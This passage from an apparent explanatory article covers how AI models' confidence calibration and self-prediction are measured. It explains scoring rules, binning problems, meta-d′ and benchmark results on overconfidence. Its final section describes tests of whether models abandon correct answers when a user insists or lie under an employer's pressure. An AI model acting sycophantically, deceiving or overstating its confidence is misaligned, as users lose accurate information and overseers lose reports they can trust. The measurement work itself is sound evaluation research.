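- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. For the chemistry system, it is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.005. Despite the name, a lower figure is better.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.01, and higher is better.
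- Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

These add up correctly, since 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205. The constant system has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score is 0.21.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains the three parts more simply. The first step is to replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, so that the chemistry system's 90% becomes 80%. The reliability term is how much this recalibration improves the Brier score. The resolution term is how much better the recalibrated system scores than a system that always states the overall accuracy, and the uncertainty term is that constant system's own score.

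| | States 90% or 60% | Recalibrated: 80% or 60% | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.611 |
| AUROC | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.5 |

The same subtraction works for other scores. On the logarithmic score, the chemistry system loses 0.022 through overconfidence and gains 0.024 through resolution, so its overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct.

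The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always improve reliability, but cannot improve resolution. But *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that the split overstates how much recalibration could improve the score, because the observed accuracies contain some luck. The 80% in the table comes from only fifty answers, so the right correction might be 75% or 85%.

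When AI systems forecast their own success, the uncertainty term in the Brier score depends on how often each system succeeds. In weather forecasting, the term is the same for all forecasters in one city because they face the same rain, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. A system that gets 95% of the chemistry questions right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is far better than the earlier chemistry system's 0.205, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A low Brier score may thus reflect knowledge of chemistry more than self-knowledge.

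The three parts also don't add up exactly to the system's score if answers with different confidences share a group. Siegert explains that they add up instead to the score the system would have received if it had stated the group's average confidence for every answer in the group.

### Why honest reports score best

A forecaster can sometimes get a better score by stating something other than what they believe, as the Weather Bureau's forecasters could before Brier's proposal. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to gain this way, and strictly proper if any departure from one's real belief makes the expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews the theory and traces the general idea back at least to 1952.

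It takes one line of algebra to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a system believes that its answer has probability *q* of being right, but states *p*. With probability *q* it pays (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it pays *p*². Its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the system states. The second is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. A system that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

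The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is not proper, though it may seem reasonable. A system that is 60% sure and says so earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. If it says 100%, it earns 0.60 on average, so the linear score rewards exaggeration.

A proper scoring rule can motivate honesty only in a system that is trying to score well. If nobody has trained a language model on the Brier score or mentioned it in the prompt, that score can't influence what the model states. Using a proper rule still matters to the tester, because an improper one may rank a system that exaggerates its confidence above an equally well-informed one that reports it accurately.

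### Bins, noise and other faults of ECE

ECE is easy to calculate for the chemistry system because the system uses only two levels of confidence. When confidence can take any value, few answers share exactly the same one, so testers group answers into ranges of confidence called bins, typically ten or fifteen of equal width. The ECE then depends on which bins they choose.

Wide bins can hide errors. In the variant where the system gets 40 of its 90% answers and 35 of its 60% answers right, the ECE is 0.10 with a separate bin for each level. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also recalibrated an image classifier's confidence and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but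 finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because each one holds few answers and chance has more effect. A perfectly calibrated system that states 90% fifty times and 60% fifty times will rarely get exactly 45 and 30 right, and ECE counts any departure from those numbers, in either direction, as error. Over many such tests of 100 questions, its measured ECE would average about 0.044. The chemistry system's 0.05 is hardly higher, so on its own it is almost no evidence of miscalibration. The reliability diagram is more informative, because a system whose stated 90% was accurate would get 40 or fewer of those fifty answers right only about one time in forty.

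The error due to chance would shrink to about 0.004 with 10,000 questions instead of 100, but it would grow with more bins. For example, if a perfectly calibrated system spread its 100 answers evenly over ten levels from 50% to 95%, its average measured ECE would be about 0.10. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in a million simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 answers and 15 bins, the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The paper also found that measured ECE can be too low as well as too high, depending on the number of answers and bins.

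On small tests, this noise even favours systems that report less informative confidence levels. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and can correctly tell which fifty have an 80% chance of being right and which fifty have a 60% chance. If it reports these figures, its measured ECE will average about 0.050. If it reports 70% for every answer, its measured ECE will average only about 0.036, because all 100 answers fall into one group and chance has less effect.

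Language models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which complicates binning. In Dai and Wang's experiments, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its stated confidences. Most bins were therefore empty or nearly empty, and a slight shift in a bin boundary could move a large share of the answers into a different bin.

### Better ways to estimate calibration error

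Many researchers use bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts 1,000 answers by confidence and divides them into 11 bins of about 91 answers each. A formula sets the number of bins based on the number of answers, so the researchers can't choose it to suit the result. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates than equal-width ones for every binned measure they tested. But when half of a model's answers share the same confidence, equal-count bins split identical values arbitrarily. It may then be better to treat each common value as its own group, as in the chemistry example. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* groups answers at exactly 100% this way.

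Other methods choose the number of bins from the data or correct for chance. Roelofs and colleagues add equal-count bins one at a time and stop when accuracy no longer rises steadily from the least confident bin to the most confident. They assume that a reversal is probably noise, so their method would be a poor choice for a model that really is less accurate when it is more confident. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models. Another method, from meteorology, estimates how much error chance would produce in each bin and subtracts it. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the subtraction method did better for perfectly calibrated models and the stopping method did better for miscalibrated ones.

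The choice of calibration measure can affect which recalibration method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers, using a detailed statistical fit to determine which was best. Selecting by ordinary ECE gave the same answer as the fit for three classifiers, while selecting by their own measure did so for seven.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the chemistry system, it is √(0.5 × 0.10²) = 0.071. This is higher than the ECE of 0.05 because squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which suits a tester who considers one badly misleading confidence level worse than several slightly wrong ones. The square of this error is the reliability term of the Brier score. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, notes that the rest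 of the Brier score is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the groups. For the chemistry system, that is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.20, and adding the reliability term of 0.005 gives the Brier score of 0.205. Root-mean-square error still needs groups and is as vulnerable to small samples as ECE.

Smoothed versions estimate the accuracy at, say, 83% confidence from all the answers near 83%, giving answers less weight the further they are from 83% instead of cutting them off at the edge of a bin. The tester still has to decide how wide a range of confidence to average over. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates equal-width, equal-count and smoothed errors for the same models, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the method.

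*V-ECE* (2026) instead uses some of the answers to work out a correction and the rest to measure how much the correction helps. A poor correction makes the estimated error too low, whereas noise makes ordinary ECE too high.

A tester can use the bootstrap to find out how precise any of these measures is. For ECE, the tester draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the ECE of the new set. After a thousand such draws, the range that contains the middle 90% of the results is a 90% interval. Kumar and colleagues used such intervals to show that the increase in measured error with finer bins was not due to chance. But the bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias. An ECE can't be negative, so even a perfectly calibrated system will usually get an interval entirely above zero.

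### How much confidence reveals for a given level of ability

AUROC has a drawback when the systems being compared differ in ability, because confidence is easier to get right on some tasks than on others. If a system has strong evidence for most of its answers, its few mistakes will tend to come from the cases where the evidence was weak, and they will be easy to spot. When all the evidence is poor, even a perfect judge of it can't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to account for this.

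It begins with d′, which measures how well someone does the task itself. Suppose a system must decide whether film-review sentences are positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives the system a certain amount of evidence, which is a point on a line. Positive sentences tend to fall further to the right and negative ones further to the left, and each kind forms a bell curve. The system answers "positive" when the point lies beyond some cutoff. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

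d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the system labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A system that guesses at random has a d′ of zero.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answers and be most confident about points far from the cutoff. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which this observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the system's does. The ratio meta-d′/d′, often called the M-ratio, is 1 if the system's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers, and less than 1 if some of that evidence is lost. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio can exceed 1 when confidence reflects information that played no part in the answer. This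 could happen if a system detected a mistake after answering.

Suppose the 100 chemistry questions had offered two choices each, and the system's errors and confidence levels were spread equally over both. Its hit rate would be 70% and its false-alarm rate 30%, for a d′ of 1.05. It gave high confidence to 40 of its 70 right answers and 10 of its 30 wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.00 to match that, so the M-ratio is about 0.95. The system's AUROC of 0.619 is low, but it is close to the best that a system with such weak evidence could achieve with two levels of confidence. The M-ratio does not depend on the numbers attached to those levels, so it is unaffected by the system saying 90% when it should say 80%. One hundred answers are far too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

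Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. They used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence always reflected only part of the available evidence. AUROC mostly followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek's confidence in judging positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral's in telling speech from writing. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher because it did better at its task, but Mistral made better use of the evidence it had.

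The M-ratio depends on strong assumptions. Researchers designed it for two-choice tasks, where it is at least plausible that the evidence falls along a single line with a cutoff between the two answers. Questions with four options or open answers have no obvious line like this. Servajean and Servajean say that testers can still apply the method to such questions by labelling answers right or wrong, but that its assumptions may then fail and some researchers prefer not to use it. Even for two-choice tasks, researchers have recently questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of ability and of a general tendency to be confident.

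Dai and Wang nevertheless report M-ratios for four-option questions and school mathematics, from 0.62 for a small Qwen3 model to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. They calculate both meta-d′ and d′ from the stated confidences, using different cutoffs, whereas d′ normally comes from the answers alone. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, but they may still be useful for comparing conditions within the experiment. Every model had a higher ratio when it gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, although GPT-5.2's ratio rose only from 0.92 to 0.95.

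### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the Brier score as the main measure. ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, which the researchers keep private so that models can't learn the answers in training. There are fifty questions on each of four subjects: spatial reasoning, calculations that require high precision, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. If a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers chose an answer at random and assigned it 25% confidence. Leaving those questions out would have flattered models that refuse the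 hard ones.

The researchers compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875. This is the score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and knows it. Such a guesser is right a quarter of the time and always states 25%, so the expected Brier score is

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline.

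But the 0.1875 baseline is the uncertainty term for a system that is right 25% of the time, and a model that is right more often can have a larger uncertainty term. The chemistry system, with 70% accuracy and some ability to spot its mistakes, would also fail to beat this baseline. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would have had by always stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence. The last column gives this score, calculated as accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

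| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
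| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than the baseline, yet its stated confidence was more useful than a constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about as useful as a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's made its score worse than a constant would have, because its confidence was clustered either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy hardly differed between the two groups. Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence improved its score by 0.079 compared with a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by 0.040. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched Claude Opus 4.6's score mainly by getting more answers right.

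ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score before rounding. The scores of the top two varied from run to run by much more than the difference between them, and GPT-5 had a slightly lower ECE than either. The smoothed calibration error also separates the leaders more clearly than ECE does, at 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. The comparison with people is weaker still. It involves one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, and whose Brier score was 0.002 higher than those of the best models.

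The variation between runs also understates how uncertain the scores are. All three runs used the same 200 questions, so they show how much a model's replies vary but not how much its scores would change with another 200. Part of each model's advantage over always stating the same confidence may also come from telling the four kinds of question apart, for instance by stating 25% whenever a fact is unknowable, and not from recognising its mistakes within any one kind.

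## Predicting one's own success before trying

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a system states before it attempts a task. It tests self-knowledge more directly than confidence in a finished answer does, because the right probability depends on which system makes the attempt. In *Blind Spots*, for example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 each stated an 88% chance of solving the same command-line task. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its forecast, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

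Asking for the forecast first stops a model from scoring well by checking its answer, but the model can still score well by judging only how hard the task is in general. It may also be able to solve the task in hidden reasoning before it states a probability. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt tells models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to solve the problem but to think briefly about the steps required and what could go wrong. A tester who can't see the reasoning can't confirm that a model followed this instruction. Switching reasoning off is safer, though it tests the model in a mode that people may seldom use for hard problems. The tester can also choose tasks that no model could solve by reasoning alone, such as repairing software that it must first explore with tools.

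### Forecasts for 1,140 programming tasks

Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut used both of the last two methods in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their first experiment used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which requires a Python function that fits a description. The model saw a task and replied with only a percentage for its chance of success. It wrote the code in a separate conversation. In the prompt for the estimate, the researchers warned the model that accepting a task and then failing would be a very costly mistake, but they did not mention overconfidence.

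The researchers tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, with reasoning switched off where necessary. Every model was overconfident, though most had an AUROC above 0.5.

More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident and had no higher AUROC. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability and AUROC tended to rise, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Part of the fall in overconfidence may reflect better programming. If a model keeps stating 90% while its success rate rises from 40% to 55%, its overconfidence falls from 50 points to 35 without any change in its forecasts. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improved forecasting, because a model can't raise its AUROC by giving every task the same number.

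### Contracts that penalise failure

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn from their record and use their forecasts to make money. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each correct program and lost a dollar for each incorrect one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation.

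The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and the researchers used every one, so the next contract was solvable half the time, whatever had come before. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would, on average, accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over nine. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so for each of them the researchers replaced any task on which its result differed from the original models'.

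This design left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, where knowing one's own abilities matters most. On the remaining tasks, a model could have earned the maximum by knowing only what is hard for language models in general. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models use their forecasts than about whether those forecasts reflect knowledge of their own abilities.

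The families differed in how much they learned:

- **GPT:** GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned much more by the ninth.
- **Claude:** The Sonnet models also greatly increased their profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, the same proportion as a perfect judge. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.
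- **Llama:** The Llama models, like the others, remained overconfident through all nine offers.

Experience improved AUROC only slightly for most models, and it made several smaller ones worse. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

A model can raise its profit without getting any better at telling which tasks it can do. Suppose it receives 200 offers and states one of three confidence levels for each:

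| Stated chance of success | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 |
| 85% | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |

If the model accepts everything, it earns $100 and loses $100. If it declines the contracts it rated 70%, it earns $80 and loses $50, for a profit of 15 cents per offer. Its forecasts and AUROC are the same in both cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in much the same way. It became much more selective, although its stated confidence fell only a little and its AUROC did not rise.

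### Reasonable decisions based on bad forecasts

Suppose a model states a 70% chance of success on contracts where its true chance is 50%. It expects to earn

0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40

per contract, so accepting looks like a good decision. Its actual average profit is

0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.

Overconfidence only wastes effort here. If failure cost two dollars, the model's estimated chance of success would still imply an average gain of 10 cents per contract, but it would actually lose 50 cents on average. Each decision would be sensible given that estimate, and the loss would come from the estimate being too high.

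Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices fitted this description. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made so far, and looked in each group for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A model that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 50%. The actual thresholds were higher, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion.

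They estimated this aversion from the point where a model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *w* is its profit so far, *u*(*w*) is the value it places on that profit, and *p* is its threshold, then

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Let a profit of zero have value 0 and a profit of one dollar have value 1. A model with no profit so far and a threshold of 80% must then give a one-dollar loss a value of −4, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, so losing a dollar matters four times as much to its decisions as gaining one.

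The researchers also report that the calculated values always rise with profit, as they should for a rational agent. But the formula guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)),

so if one extra dollar has positive value, the next must too, for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The real evidence for rationality is that the models kept to their thresholds. Even this is weak for a model that accepts almost everything, because a low enough threshold will fit nearly all its choices. The models also wrote their forecast just before their decision in the same reply, which would encourage the two to agree.

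The models' apparent risk aversion may partly come from following instructions or learning from past failures. The prompt included instructions to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence. A model that has failed half the tasks it gave an 80% chance of success has good reason to require an estimate above 80% before accepting the next contract, even if it is risk-neutral.

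### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment allowed hidden reasoning because its tasks were too long for a model to solve without it. Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real software projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting some models twice because they were run at different reasoning settings.

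Most models did not forecast better as they became familiar with each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better at separating successes from failures, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

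*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports the opposite trend on harder tasks, from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A separate agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. The drop did not help identify failing attempts, since estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed. The difference from the earlier result may come from the method, because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas here the separate agent was instructed to look for signs of confusion.

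### Results for newer models

The models in the contract experiment are no longer current, but later ones make similar errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, agents forecast their success on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks after reading the project's files, but could not run or change the code. In *Blind Spots*, published in October 2026, models saw only the instructions for 100 command-line tasks. The table gives the signed gap in percentage points. As in the ConfidenceBench table, the last column gives the Brier score a model would get by always stating its overall success rate.

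| | Success rate | Signed gap | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software repair** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| **Command-line tasks** | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | +13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | +22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +38 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

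All six models would have scored better if they had given their overall success rate as the forecast for every task. Any benefit from telling easy tasks from hard ones was smaller than the harm from overconfidence. The comparison is demanding because a model would need to know its success rate, but a user with a record of past tasks would know it.

GLM-5.2 came closest to a useful forecast. On a second, harder set of command-line tasks, its success rate fell to 62% and its overconfidence grew to 15 points. The two small models were overconfident by 24 and 41 points on these tasks. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

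The software-repair forecasts separated successes from failures poorly. Their AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for the two higher scores ran from about 0.50 to above 0.75, so even those scores are compatible with almost no ability to separate successes from failures.

### Does it help to ask before the answer?

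Models often state lower confidence when they don't answer the question. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. The models saw ten questions at a time and estimated how many they could answer correctly, and they answered the questions separately. For comparison, the researchers also asked for a similar count after the models had answered all ten, and for a percentage confidence with each answer. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level.

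| | Percentage with each answer | Count after answering ten | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper's results table swaps the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the figures here come from its results for each subject. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore had the 58% improvement over the first method that the paper attributes to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o improved by 43%.

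The middle and last columns use the same kind of estimate, so asking for a count instead of a percentage can't by itself explain the lower error in the last column. But on college biology, where Llama 3 70B got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points with advance estimates. At that accuracy there is little room for overconfidence, so the model was almost certainly underconfident. Asking in advance seems to have lowered confidence generally, which reduced error on hard subjects but increased it on some easy ones. Only GPT-4o's estimates became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty. Estimates for ten questions at once also can't show whether a model knows which of the ten it will miss.

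Xu and colleagues also found that models gave lower estimates when told to answer as a layman and higher ones when told to answer as an expert, though their accuracy was similar in both roles. A model's stated forecast can therefore depend partly on what it has learned about how laymen and experts talk.

On software tasks, forecasts made before the attempt may separate successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, forecasts had a higher AUROC than reviews for all three models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the attempt would depend on knowing the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewing agent saw plausible code and gave 82%, but the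 code failed. Results for calibration were mixed, since reviewing the finished work reduced Gemini 3 Pro's extreme overconfidence but slightly increased GPT-5.2-Codex's.

People seem to learn more than language models do from attempting a task. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Trent Cash and colleagues found that people who had overestimated themselves lowered their estimates after a task, while models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, because paying programmers for such long tasks would have been too expensive. They note that in Cash's tests, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, models were generally about as good as people, or better, at telling when they would be right. That may not hold for programming.

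### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking models about effort or ability may be more informative than asking about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate, from 1 to 10, their effort, ability, understanding and confidence, along with more emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Effort and ability usually separated right from wrong answers at least as well as confidence did. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recall. On the harder tasks, the AUROC of each model's best rating exceeded that of confidence by an average of 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results. More elaborate prompts also raised the AUROC of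 confidence for OpenAI's model to 0.89, the same as for its ability rating.

The paper also describes effort as better calibrated than confidence, but this result is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a prediction of a 70% chance of success. The researchers had to convert the ratings into probabilities before comparing them with results. Larger models did report less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings reflect the model as well as the task.

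The models gave all those ratings after answering. In a smaller test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues told models to consider their confidence, ability or effort before deciding whether to answer a hard question. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six models, as a percentage of the questions each chose to answer.

| | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence | Considered ability | Considered effort | Considered all three |
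|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Declining questions at random would not raise these percentages on average, so Claude and DeepSeek must have had some idea of which questions they would get wrong. It is less clear that thinking about effort improved that judgement, because, as in the contract experiment, a model can get a better result from the same forecasts by becoming more selective. The paper also reports an F1 score for how well a model chooses which questions to decline, but this doesn't settle the question. Claude's score rose from 0.49 when it considered confidence to 0.59 when it considered effort, but it would have scored about 0.84 by declining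 every question, because it got most of them wrong.

Considering effort and ability made Gemini 3 Flash's ratings better predictors of which questions it would get right, but it still answered nearly all of them.

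## Predicting one's own behaviour

A user might want to know whether a model would abandon a correct answer when challenged, or lie when an employer pressed it to. A tester can ask the model to predict its behaviour, then put it in that situation and see what it does.

### Turning a tendency into a score

A single occasion is weak evidence of a tendency, so testers measure how often the model does something in each of several conditions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests sycophancy this way, using exam questions from 57 subjects and treating each subject as one condition. The model answers 20 questions, the user insists on a different option, and the tester counts how often the model gives up a correct answer. Separately, the tester asks the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. A reply of "20" amounts to 20% confidence that it will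 give in on any one occasion.

This produces a predicted rate and a measured rate for every subject. Three measures compare them:

- The Pearson correlation shows whether the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones. If *p*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the predicted and actual rates in condition *i*, and *p̄* and *ā* are their averages, it is Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √(Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²). It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.
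- The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between predicted and actual rates, regardless of direction.
- The signed bias is the signed gap applied to rates: the average of predicted minus actual, which is negative if the model understates the behaviour.

Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time in one subject, 30% in a second and 50% in a third. The table shows scores for four possible sets of predictions, with errors in percentage points.

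| Predicted rates | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 20%, 40% | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 1 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | undefined | 13.3 | 0 |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | −1 | 26.7 | 0 |

The predictions in the first row correlate perfectly with the truth but are each 10 points too low. Those in the last row have no bias, but their order is exactly reversed. Blandfort and Pawar use correlation as their main measure and assign a constant prediction a correlation of zero.

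Chance also affects measured rates, which limits the correlation that even a perfect prediction can reach. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose a model's true rates over many subjects are 10%, 30% and 50% in equal shares, and the tester makes 20 attempts in each subject. Someone who knew the true rates would reach a correlation of about 0.86 with the measured ones. If the true rates were 25%, 30% and 35%, the same person would reach only about 0.37, and a correlation of 0.3 would be nearly as good as possible, because chance would move the measured rates more than the real differences would.

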